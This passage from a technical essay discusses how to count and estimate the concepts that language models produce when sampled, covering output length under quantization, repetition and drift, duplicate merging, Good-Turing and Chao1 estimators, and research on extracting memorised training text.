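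Researchers who measure variety in wording have the same problem. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) shows that the share of distinct words falls sharply as texts get longer, even when every text comes from the same artificial distribution. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) deals with this by ranking each text's variety only against texts of the same length.

Comparing the versions at equal token counts is better but still imperfect, because the original Qwen spread its 52,600 tokens over 8,192 outputs, while AWQ would generate that many in about 3,300. If first terms are mostly common ones, more of the original's tokens went to repeating them. Counting only the first term in each output would remove this difference, because each version would then contribute 8,192 terms that depend only on the prompt.

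Hong and You say in their main text that AWQ's advantage persists after they adjust for length, but they acknowledge in the appendix that the adjustment substantially reduces it for Qwen. They also suggest that AWQ may simply have flattened the model's probabilities, much as a higher temperature would, and that testing this would require matching the temperatures of the two versions. AWQ probably did bring out more concepts in Qwen, but stopping accounts for more than half of the apparent gain.

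The Llama result is much more reliable. The original model averaged 15.6 tokens per output and the AWQ version 15.9, so length makes little difference, and the advantage stays near 1.3 on every basis.

### Stopping in the other comparisons

The 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen stopped after about 2.3 tokens on average, which explains some but not all of its drop to 55 concepts. With the same number of tokens, the original would have produced roughly 190.

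The corresponding version of Llama had the opposite problem and always ran to the 16-token limit. Only 53% of its lines contained a usable concept, compared with 99% for the original. Because it never stopped, it gained the most from a higher limit. In the test on Git, it produced fewer concepts than the original with 16 tokens (1,542 against 1,654) but more with 32 (4,131 against 3,139), when it even overtook AWQ. Many of the extra concepts are probably nonsense, but the raw count doesn't distinguish them from valid ones.

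Length also explains some of the differences between the five wordings of the law request. Outputs averaged 4.6 tokens for the version that begins "List legal concepts" and 3.4 for the one asking for concepts "commonly appearing" in exam materials. The first version produced 64% more concepts, but only 22% more per token. Top-p barely changed the average length, so early stopping doesn't explain the concepts it removed.

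Quantization usually affects length much less than it did in Qwen. *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with three compressed versions on 750 questions. The original model's answers averaged about 2,060 tokens, and the compressed versions' answers were 0.25% to 5.36% shorter. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), compressed versions of Qwen3-8B wrote 2% to 3% more reasoning before answering school mathematics problems, a much smaller difference than the 19% variation between repeated runs.

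These models were answering questions, and answers usually have a natural end. But a list of legal terms can stop after any line, so a small change in the end-of-sequence probability can greatly change its length.

A trial with a much higher token limit shows whether the usual limit is cutting outputs short. *GHOST-Q* (2026) ran such a trial on models that describe images. At the usual limit of 256 tokens, 88% of descriptions reached the limit, and for one model the share fell from 79% to 73% after 4-bit compression. At 1,024 tokens, none of the 90 trial descriptions reached the limit, and the longest was 769 tokens. Anyone who compares counts should report each model's average output length and the share of its outputs that reached the limit.

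### Two descriptions of perplexity

Hong and You argue that concept coverage detects effects of compression that perplexity misses. This claim is hard to judge because their paper gives two incompatible accounts of how they measured perplexity. The main text says they measured it on explanations of 200 extracted concepts, but the appendix says they measured it only on the wording of the original request.

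The main text's description fits the reported numbers better. A single fixed request would give one value per model, but the paper reports a mean, median and standard deviation over 200 concepts, and a correlation with how often each concept appeared.

The perplexity figures only partly support the claim. For law, mean perplexity was 2.51 for the original Llama and 2.67 for the AWQ version, a small increase compared with the 31% rise in concepts. But the 4-bit GPTQ version had a perplexity of around 100,000, a clear sign that the model had collapsed.

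### When long outputs start repeating

Outputs of 16 tokens are too short to show what happens when a model keeps writing for pages. Kwon and Zou allowed up to 4,096 tokens and found that 6.8% of outputs contained degenerate text. They counted text as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the output.

DeepSeek repeated itself least often, in 1.9% of outputs, compared with 10.3% for Qwen. When it did, it started earliest, after 2,972 characters on average, compared with 6,314 for Qwen and 6,922 for GPT-OSS. In more than 96% of cases, the repetition continued until the token limit.

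These rates depend on the token limit. At roughly four characters per token, Qwen's average starting point is about 1,600 tokens into the text, so many of the cases would probably not have appeared with a limit of 1,000 tokens. More would probably have appeared with a limit above 4,096.

The repeated phrases averaged 250 characters for Qwen, 218 for Llama and 143 for DeepSeek. GPT-OSS's averaged only 42 because many were formatting, such as an empty code block. Polite phrases such as "feel free to" and "let me know" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's degenerate texts and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's, but only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. A few repeated passages contained links to personal social-media accounts.

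Repetition can badly distort a count of every mention. If Qwen starts repeating a 250-character phrase after 6,314 characters and continues to the limit, the phrase and each term in it appear about 40 times. Generation frequency avoids this because it counts each output only once.

Decoding methods that search for the most likely text are known to produce repetition, but these outputs came from random sampling. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied similar loops in models that write long chains of reasoning. Looping was common at low temperatures and less common in larger models. Smaller models trained to imitate a larger one looped a lot even when the larger one rarely did, which suggests imperfect learning is a major cause.

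On an artificial task, Pipis and colleagues also found that a model's errors at different steps tend to be related, so it keeps choosing the same few options. A higher temperature broke up the loops but did not correct the underlying errors, and the outputs were still much longer than necessary.

### Drift in long outputs

Long outputs can also fail by becoming less and less predictable. During training, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but during sampling it predicts from its own output, including any earlier mistakes.

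Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, measured this drift with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. At step t of the model's own texts, the average entropy is

H_t = average of −log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁)

The same average over human text gives the model's log loss. The two should stay close if the model's long outputs resemble human text, but they diverged. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long outputs. The other three models tested also drifted, though one model's perplexity rose only from 28.1 to 34.7.

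Braverman and colleagues also proved that a small error at each step doesn't guarantee a small error over a long text. If ε is the model's average error per token, the entropy at step t can differ from the log loss by as much as about

ε + √(εt)

For a small ε, the second term dominates, so the possible gap is about eight times as large at token 1,024 as at token 16. The formula gives a worst case, and the gap in real models may be much smaller.

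Newer and larger base models still drift. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested models of up to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Pythia families. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose as the outputs grew longer, while the log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. The large models drifted about as much as the small ones on articles and stories, but less on programs.

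Their explanation starts from rare words. Suppose that a model goes off course whenever it writes a word that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the word at rank r is proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of writing such a word at any step is about

C × m^(1/α − 1)

where m is the number of words in the training data and C is a constant. For programs, α is about 1.5, so a thousand times as much data makes the chance ten times smaller. For stories, α is about 1.1, and the same increase only halves it. More data keeps bringing in new rare words, each of which the model has seen only once.

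The simple model predicted the measured trends fairly well, but three datasets aren't enough to establish it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) offers another theory, in which errors add up over a text until they exceed a fixed tolerance, which takes only one wrong token if the tolerance is zero.

Cao and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had lower entropy than their base models but predicted human text less well. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy was too low, which earlier work links to repetition. This may help explain why Kwon and Zou's assistant-trained models produced so many loops, although neither study tested the connection.

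Drift makes a concept that appears 3,000 tokens into an output weaker evidence than one near the start, because the model may have been responding to its own earlier mistakes. Lowering the temperature or using top-p reduces drift but also removes rare concepts. Recording the position of every concept and checking whether later ones fail verification more often is safer. If they do, the investigator can ignore everything after a certain point without sampling again.

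## Merging duplicates and estimating what was missed

A model can write the same concept in several ways, so the number of concepts counted in a sample depends on which lines the investigator's program treats as the same. Even a perfectly merged list contains only the concepts that appeared in the sample. An investigator can estimate how many more the same protocol would produce with more sampling, but the estimate depends mostly on the number of concepts that appear once or twice, and merging errors affect their number the most.

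### Merging by spelling

Hong and You normalise each line before they compare names, which includes making plurals singular. This step sometimes shortens words wrongly. In their published examples for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Nemo, two of the 21 models they checked against court records, "due process" has become "due proces" and "habeas corpus" has become "habeas corpu", apparently because the program removed the final s as if it were a plural ending. This hardly changes the count, since every copy of a term loses the same letter, but it can make real terms fail the search of court records. "Legal analysi" failed, although court opinions surely contain "legal analysis".

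The program also doesn't remove list numbers. In Mistral-Nemo's outputs, "hearsay" appeared 178 times and "1. hearsay" 71 times, and the program counted them as two concepts.

It then merges names with similar spelling. The Levenshtein distance between two names is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The program calculates

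similarity = 100 × (1 − distance / length of the longer name)

and merges two names if the result is at least 90. The examples in the table follow from the formula.

| Names | Similarity | Merged at 90? | Merged at 85? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consideration", "considerations" | 92.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "intentional tort", "unintentional tort" | 88.9 | No | Yes |
| "constitutional search and seizure", "unconstitutional search and seizure" | 94.3 | Yes | Yes |
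| "hearsay", "1. hearsay" | 70.0 | No | No |
| "assumption of risk", "volenti non fit injuria" | under 40 | No | No |

In practice, converting names to the singular would already have merged the first pair. The formula allows one changed character for every ten in the longer name, regardless of how the change affects the meaning. It can therefore merge names with opposite meanings if they are long enough, but it always keeps "volenti non fit injuria" separate from "assumption of risk", the English name for the same legal defence.

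Hong and You repeated the merging with thresholds of 85 and 95. The original Llama had 5,212 concepts at 85 and 5,259 at both 90 and 95, and none of the ten model versions they tested changed by as much as 1%, so the exact threshold matters little in this range. But the test can't show whether the program merged synonyms. Their similarity is usually far below 85, so the counts would be just as stable if synonyms made up a fifth of the list.

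Lowering the threshold from 95 to 90 merged no additional names in any of the ten lists, which is odd. It should have merged any two names of 10 to 19 characters that differ by a single letter, and a list of 5,000 names would probably contain a few such pairs. Normalising may have removed them already, or the program may never have compared them, since it uses the length of names to decide which pairs to check.

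### Merging by meaning

Other methods compare meanings. One common rule for whole sentences uses a language model to test whether two answers imply each other, and counts them as the same if they do (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*). This rule doesn't suit lists of terms very well, because a single term such as "hearsay" doesn't imply anything.

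*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical rule, counting two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this rule, two stories with the same plot are the same story even if the characters have different names. That makes sense for a user who wants a new story, but an investigator collecting the names a model knows would lose some of them.

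Researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand, trained a small language model on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The model agreed with the human labels more often than measures of shared wording did. Their paper gives the model's accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. To group outputs, the program compares each new output with one random member of every existing group and puts it in the first group that matches, so the result can depend on the order of the outputs.

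NoveltyBench usually sorts ten outputs per prompt, and errors do limited damage at that scale. They would do far more in a sample of thousands, because each new output has to be judged different from every existing group before it can start its own. If a judge wrongly matches 5% of different pairs, with independent errors, a new concept has a 0.95^k chance of starting its own group when there are already k groups. It is wrongly merged 40% of the time when there are 10 groups and more than 99% of the time when there are 100. At that error rate, 8,192 outputs that are all different would end up in only about 120 groups, and the investigator might conclude that the model had no more concepts to produce.

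Comparing embeddings takes less computation. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, reject a new idea if its embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.85 with that of any earlier idea. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. Their method can match "smart water bottle" with "intelligent hydration vessel", which a comparison of spelling would miss.

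The threshold matters more here. When Lingo and Chhajer raised it from 0.80 to 0.95, accepted ideas rose from 869 to 999 out of 1,000. Part of the increase may have come from their system's use of accepted ideas to write later prompts. Embeddings measure how related two texts are, so they may well place "intentional tort" and "unintentional tort" close together.

When a good reference work exists, an investigator can merge by its entries instead. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) treated two theorem names as the same if they led to the same page on Wikipedia or one of two mathematical sites, and they matched disease names to identifiers in a medical database. This method handles synonyms well and removes invented names, but it also discards real concepts that the reference work lacks. Finding such concepts is one of the main reasons to sample a model without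 a list of questions.

### Keeping the counts

A merged list of concepts doesn't show how often each one appeared. In Gemma-2-9B's outputs, the statute of limitations appeared 440 times and "subpoena" once, but each takes up one line in the list. The investigator needs the counts to find the core concepts, check whether rare concepts fail verification more often, and estimate how many concepts the sample missed.

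The best solution is to keep the list and the counts, along with every original spelling in each merged group. A group's label alone can be misleading. For example, Gemma's entry for the statute of limitations reads "statue of limitation", and its entry for constitutional law reads "contitutional law". With the original spellings, readers could see whether the model usually made these errors or the program picked a rare misspelling as the label. They could also redo the merging with a different rule without sampling the model again.

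This section is about duplicates in a model's outputs. Removing duplicate documents from the training data is a different operation, which changes what the model learns.

### Showing the model its earlier outputs

Another way to deal with repeats is to prevent them. Lingo and Chhajer asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for ideas in 200 batches of five. When the model had no record of earlier batches, 34% of its exam-question ideas in the last 50 batches closely resembled one from the first 50, compared with 8.4% of its creative-writing prompts and 4% of its packaging ideas.

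Their system writes a new prompt for each batch. The prompt lists the ten most recently accepted ideas, five ideas from overcrowded areas and the number of ideas in each category, with instructions to avoid repeats and fill the gaps. The system also rotates between four instructions, such as reversing an assumption behind recent ideas. The share of late repeats fell to zero in all three subjects, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the system had already rejected every idea above the similarity threshold that defines a repeat. Better evidence is that the packaging ideas formed 17 or 18 clusters in each of three runs, compared with 2 to 17 without the system.

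Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with a simpler method. They asked three models for another answer while leaving the previous answers in the conversation, and variety rose to roughly that of eight human writers. Rewording the prompt or telling the model to give unique answers helped only a little. They conclude that the variety doesn't exist in the models' ordinary output distributions and that users have to draw it out.

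These methods help find more concepts, but they change the distribution the investigator is sampling. Each batch follows a different prompt, which depends on what the model wrote before. Frequencies from such a run therefore don't estimate the probability of a concept after any single prompt.

Lingo and Chhajer's system also changes the distribution by filtering out predictable ideas. The model estimates how likely another model would be to produce each idea, and the system discards those rated 10% or higher. When they applied this filter to 1,000 ideas from the run without memory, it rejected 852, of which 826 were not near-duplicates of anything earlier. An investigator who used this filter would lose most of what the model normally writes. Concepts found by showing the model its earlier outputs belong in a separate list from those found by independent sampling.

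### How the list grows

When outputs are independent, the simplest way to check whether a sample is large enough is to plot the number of distinct concepts against the number of outputs. If the curve flattens, more sampling will add little. Hong and You counted the concepts in successively larger parts of their law samples with the 16-token limit.

| Outputs | Original Llama | Original Qwen |
|---|---|---|
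| 256 | 381 | 43 |
| 512 | 654 | 67 |
| 1,024 | 1,126 | 103 |
| 2,048 | 1,855 | 139 |
| 4,096 | 3,084 | 243 |
| 8,192 | 5,259 | 384 |

They describe the result as "soft saturation", because each additional output brings fewer new concepts than before. That is true, but it doesn't mean that the list is nearly complete. The numbers fit a power law, in which the number of concepts S grows with the number of outputs N as

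S = A × N^β

Here A is a constant, and β is 1 if every output adds equally many new concepts and 0 if none adds any. For Llama, the first and last rows give

β = log(5,259 / 381) / log(8,192 / 256) ≈ 0.76

Llama's exponent stays between 0.72 and 0.78 each time the number of outputs doubles, with no steady decline. A power law through its counts at 256 and 4,096 outputs predicts about 5,200 concepts at 8,192 outputs, close to the actual 5,259. Qwen's exponent is about 0.63, so its list grows more slowly, but it hasn't levelled off either.

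A power law with a positive exponent never levels off, even though the growth per output keeps falling. If the same power law held, 100 times as many outputs from Llama would give about 170,000 concepts, which is implausibly many for the bar exam. Either growth would eventually fall below the power law, or many of the new concepts would be variants, irrelevant terms or inventions.

### The probability of something new

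The counts of rare concepts can also show how incomplete a list is. Suppose that an investigator makes n independent draws, each of which gives one concept, and that concept c has probability p_c. The unseen mass is the total probability of all concepts that have not appeared, or in other words the chance that the next draw gives something new. A concept stays unseen through n draws with probability (1 − p_c)^n, so

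expected unseen mass = Σ p_c × (1 − p_c)^n

Let f₁ be the number of concepts that appear exactly once, known as singletons. Concept c can make its single appearance in any of the n draws, which gives

expected f₁ = Σ n × p_c × (1 − p_c)^(n − 1)

Dividing the second formula by n gives the first, except that the exponent is n − 1 instead of n. For a large sample the difference is negligible. The estimate is therefore

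unseen mass ≈ f₁ / n

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next draw produces a new concept at f₁/n, where n is the number of draws and f₁ is the number of concepts that appeared exactly once. Any one of the draws could have come last, and it would then have produced a new concept only if that concept appeared nowhere else in the sample, which is true of f₁ of the n draws.

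In an example with 1,000 draws and 300 distinct concepts, 180 concepts appear once and 45 appear twice. The unseen mass is 180 / 1,000, so the next draw has about an 18% chance of being a new concept. The share of concepts missed is usually higher than 18%, because unseen concepts are usually rare and it takes many of them to make up 18% of the probability.

McCabe and colleagues use a formula that ignores this difference. With k for the number of distinct items seen, it is

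total ≈ k × n / (n − f₁)

which gives about 366 in the example. The formula would be right if all concepts were equally likely. When they aren't, it usually gives too low a total. It also fails when every item appears only once, because n − f₁ is then zero. McCabe and colleagues needed to count the different meanings in only ten answers to a question, where this often happens, so they combined the formula with a measure of how strongly the answers imply one another. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) proposes another combination of this kind, whose advantage is also largest when there are few samples.

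Good-Turing and the power law together suggest that roughly three quarters of the concepts on Llama's list appeared in only one output each. When Good-Turing is applied to whole outputs, f₁ is the number of concepts that appear in exactly one output, and f₁ / N estimates the average number of new concepts in the next output. Under the power law, that number should be about β × S / N. Setting the two equal gives f₁ ≈ β × S, or about 4,000 of Llama's 5,259 concepts.

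### The smallest plausible total

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest after catching only some of them. A common solution is Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, which also uses f₂, the number of concepts that appear exactly twice.

Let λ_c = n × p_c be the number of times concept c should appear on average. If concepts are individually rare, the number of appearances approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and the expected numbers of concepts that appear zero times, once and twice are

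f₀ = Σ e^(−λ_c)

f₁ = Σ λ_c × e^(−λ_c)

f₂ = ½ × Σ λ_c² × e^(−λ_c)

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the square of the middle sum is never larger than the product of the other two sums. Since the last sum is 2 × f₂, it follows that f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, so

f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

In the example, the number of unseen concepts is at least 180² / (2 × 45) = 360, and the total is at least about 660. So the sample has found less than half of the concepts, although the ones it found account for about 82% of the probability.

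The result is a lower bound because a model may have any number of concepts too rare to appear even among the singletons. It is also uncertain because a count of 45 could easily be 7 higher or lower by chance, which would put the total anywhere from about 610 to 730.

Errors in the list do more damage. Hong and You's samples contain one-off items such as "escolar.py", "mysqli connect errno" and "sure, here's a random start", which look like fragments of code and the start of a reply. Unmerged variants such as "1. bifurcation of proceedings" can also be singletons. The table shows how such items would change the example.

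| Situation | Distinct | Singletons | Unseen mass | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as observed | 300 | 180 | 18% | 660 |
| 30 singletons are variants of common concepts | 270 | 150 | 15% | 520 |
| 60 singletons are inventions | 240 | 120 | 12.8% | 400 |

The 60 invented names make up 6% of the draws but add 260 to the estimated total. Invented names vary much more than real ones, so they tend to be singletons, and a model that makes up more names appears to know more. Verification therefore has to come before estimation. If the check rejects real concepts, as it did with "legal analysi", the estimate will be too low.

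### Estimating what a model did not express

Li and colleagues applied these ideas in a method called KnowSum, which they used on nine assistant-trained models. The method samples a model, removes invalid answers, merges duplicates, counts how often each item appears and estimates how many more would appear with further sampling. They asked each model 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorems and 3,000 times for a list of 50 diseases. They used temperature 1 without top-p because this gave the highest totals in their tests.

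Their estimator predicts the number of new items in a further t × n draws. With the same Poisson assumption as for Chao1, the expected number is

t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

where f₃ is the number of items that appear three times, and so on. For t = 1 this works well. For t = 100, it multiplies f₃ by a million, so chance differences in the counts make the result useless. KnowSum uses only the first k terms and shrinks them, multiplying the term for items that appear s times by the probability of at least s successes in k trials, each with a success rate of 1/(t + 1). For k = 6 and t = 100, the estimate becomes

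5.8f₁ − 14.3f₂ + 19.0f₃ − 14.2f₄ + 5.7f₅ − 0.9f₆

The table shows the results for six of the models. A theorem had to have the word "theorem" in its name.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Mistral-7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
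| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but its estimated total is lower than GPT-4o's because fewer of its theorems were rare. Li and colleagues consider the ranking by estimated total more plausible, since GPT-4o learned from more text. They conclude that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge.

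The other rows make it doubtful that the totals measure knowledge. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, has slightly more theorems than GPT-4o and about six times as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet very likely knew more than 201 theorems. It probably kept naming the same famous ones, and an estimate based on repeated answers to one prompt can't account for theorems the model would almost never name in reply to that prompt. Clearer instructions and a request for 20 names instead of 10 raised both the observed and the estimated totals, which also suggests that the estimate depends on the whole protocol.

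Another problem is that the totals in the table extrapolate much further than Li and colleagues tested. They hid part of their data and used the estimator to predict how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part, while the totals assume 100 times as much sampling.

They chose 100 because the estimate stopped growing at around t = 80. However, the formula makes the estimate level off whatever the data, because as t increases, the six weights above approach 6, −15, 20, −15, 6 and −1 and then hardly change. The levelling off is therefore not evidence that a model would run out of theorems.

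### When the draws aren't independent

All these estimates assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. KnowSum counts each theorem in an answer as a separate draw, so 30,000 answers with 20 theorems each become 600,000 draws. But theorems in the same answer aren't independent, and neither are the terms within one of Hong and You's outputs.

Counting each concept at most once per output solves most of this problem. The number of outputs that contain a concept then depends only on the concept's probability of appearing in an output, and the formulas for f₀, f₁ and f₂ still hold on average if the outputs are independent. Concepts that tend to appear together still make the estimate less certain.

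Hong and You's evenly spaced codes cause a different error. With random codes, a text expected to appear 0.5 times per run appears once in 30% of runs and twice in about 8%. With evenly spaced codes, it appears once in half of all runs and never twice. The sample therefore has too many texts that appear once and too few that appear twice, which makes both the estimated unseen mass and the Chao1 total too high. The effect is probably weaker for concepts than for whole texts, but Hong and You did not measure it. A sample for these estimates should use ordinary random draws.

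## What unprompted samples show about the training data

A model's outputs are also evidence about the text it learned from. The evidence is strongest when a sample contains a long passage that appears word for word in the training data. The share of samples about a topic is much weaker evidence, because duplicate documents, later training and the opening text can all change it.

### Copied passages in GPT-2's output

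In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered training text from the largest version of GPT-2 by sampling with little or no prompt. OpenAI had trained the model on 40 GB of text from web pages linked on Reddit. The pages were public, but OpenAI had never released the collection, so the researchers couldn't look up passages in advance.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" uses three sets of 200,000 samples, each 256 tokens long. For the first set, the model received only a start-of-text token, and each following token was sampled from the 40 most likely. The second set used a temperature that fell from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens, to make the beginnings more varied. In the third set, each sample continued 5 to 10 tokens of text from a separate crawl of the web, so these samples weren't unprompted.

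Carlini and colleagues could not check 600,000 texts by hand, so they ranked them by how likely they were to contain copied text. Ranking by low perplexity alone worked poorly because it favoured texts such as "I love you" repeated over and over, which are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. Most of the better rankings looked for text that was predictable for GPT-2 but not by a second measure. One such measure used a smaller version of GPT-2. Another used the compression program zlib, and this moved repetitive text down the list because such text compresses well.

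The researchers ranked each of three sets of samples in six ways, which gave 18 lists, and picked 100 candidates from near the top of each list. They searched the web for all 1,800, and OpenAI then compared them with the training data. The comparison confirmed 604 distinct copied passages, although it allowed for small differences and may have let through a few false matches.

| How the samples began | Confirmed of 100, ranked by perplexity | Confirmed of 100, ranked against zlib | Distinct passages from all six rankings |
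|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text token, top-k 40 | 9 | 59 | 191 |
| Start-of-text token, falling temperature | 3 | 46 | 140 |
| A few words of web text, top-k 40 | 39 | 67 | 273 |

The 604 passages are a third of the candidates but only 0.1% of the samples. Neither figure measures how much of GPT-2's output is copied, because the researchers chose candidates that looked suspicious and never examined the other 598,200 texts. News reports were the largest group, with 109 passages, followed by log files and error reports with 79. Another 54 were licences, terms of use or copyright notices.

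### Why the sampling scheme changed the yield

To copy a passage without a prompt, a model has to write the beginning of the passage and then continue it correctly:

P(passage) = P(beginning) × P(rest | beginning)

Suppose a model writes the first 50 tokens of a passage in only one of every billion outputs, and then continues the passage correctly 16% of the time. The whole passage appears in about one of every six billion outputs, so an investigator is very unlikely to see it.

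Starting each sample with a few words of web text increases the first factor for many passages, which probably explains why that set gave the most copies. The falling temperature had a similar purpose. Without it, GPT-2 often produced the same texts, and several hundred of the 200,000 samples in the first set were copies of the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a video-streaming site. But at the starting temperature of 10, the first few tokens are almost random, so many samples may have begun in ways that no real document does.

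Truncation can also increase the number of copied passages in a sample while reducing the number of rare concepts. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that a smaller k or a lower temperature made models reproduce more training text. Once a model has started a memorised passage, the passage's next token is usually among the most likely, and truncation excludes the unlikely tokens that would interrupt the copy.

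A model can store much more text than it produces from a given prompt. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of π, but it continued "pi is 3.14159" with 799. Carlini and colleagues also found 273 passages by prompting GPT-2 with web text. They couldn't reliably reproduce any of these by reusing the same opening, but they reproduced nearly all of them by giving the model all the text that had preceded the passage.

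*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) replaced the earlier manual checks with an automated search. It reports that 0.135% of the tokens GPT-2 generated belonged to copied text, with 165,628 distinct copied sequences of 50 tokens. For OPT-1.3B, a Meta model of similar size, the figures were 0.031% and 38,941. These sequences can overlap, so a copied passage of 250 tokens contains 201 of them, and the count isn't comparable with the earlier 604. The study estimates by extrapolation that GPT-2's total is 692,314, about four times the number found.

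### Calculating the chance of a copy

An investigator who already has the training text doesn't need to wait for a copy to appear. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave models the first 50 tokens of a training document and multiplied the probabilities of the 50 tokens that really followed. The result, q, is the chance that the model continues the document exactly. The number of attempts needed to see the continuation at least once with probability p is

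n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

In one example, Pythia-12B, an open model with published training data, had a 16.2% chance of continuing the text exactly. Fourteen attempts give a 90% chance of producing at least one exact copy. Greedy decoding would never produce it, because the correct 37th token was only the second most likely.

The usual test for memorised text uses greedy decoding, which misses many memorised passages. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in their training data. Pythia-2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the emails with greedy decoding and could reproduce up to 9.04% with repeated sampling. The figures for Pythia-12B were 3.07% and 16.07%.

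The choice of test can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia-1B reproduced more emails than GPT-Neo-1.3B under greedy decoding, but fewer under repeated sampling, at every number of attempts tested.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that such averages can hide very large differences between documents. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training.

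Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages. But 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lay within passages the model would reproduce at least half the time when given the preceding 50 tokens. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel, the share was 0.12%.

Both studies gave the model the true beginning of each passage, so their results measure only the second factor in the formula for an unprompted copy. They show what a model has stored, but not how often a book will turn up in unprompted samples. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also reports recovering long passages of books from commercial assistants.

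### Telling a copy from a good prediction

A short match may not be a copy, because a capable model can sometimes guess the next few words of a text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. Under greedy decoding, the model correctly predicted the next ten tokens for about 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages it had not seen. Roughly 24% of the apparent copies could therefore be ordinary prediction.

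Their remedy is to give every suspected copy a matched comparison. The investigator collects N texts of the same kind that the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training ended, and scores them by exactly the same method. The p-value of a suspected copy is

(1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If four of 999 unseen texts score at least as high as the suspected copy, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The suspected copy would then count as memorised at a threshold of 1%, which wrongly flags at most 1% of unseen texts. This holds only if the unseen texts are comparable to the suspected copy. A text that fails the test may still be stored in the weights, since a different prompt might make the model produce it.

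Cooper and colleagues use two quotations to show why the comparison is necessary. An earlier method searched for a short prompt that would make a model produce a given sentence, and counted success as evidence of memorisation. With Llama 2 13B, it succeeded on ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take," but also on a remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended.

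Chance quickly stops being a plausible explanation as passages get longer. For 50-token passages from books, the probability threshold for counting a passage as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ could therefore count as memorised, although nobody could draw enough samples to see it. But a legal term of two or three tokens is too short to trace to any document, so a list of sampled concepts can't show which texts a model was trained on.

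A long match is good evidence that a model saw those words somewhere, but it may not identify the source, because other documents may contain the same words. Microsoft's Phi-4 reproduced a few passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection that was not part of its training data. The passages were quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, both of which appear in many other places.

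### How duplicates dominate the copies

Training datasets contain many duplicates, which account for most of the text that models copy. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) compares three models of 1.5 billion parameters each. One was trained on C4, a large collection of web text, another on a version of C4 without near-identical documents, and the third on a version without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more.

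Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt, sampling each token from the 50 most likely. The researchers counted a token as copied if it was part of a 50-token sequence that also appeared in the training data.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-identical documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
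| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

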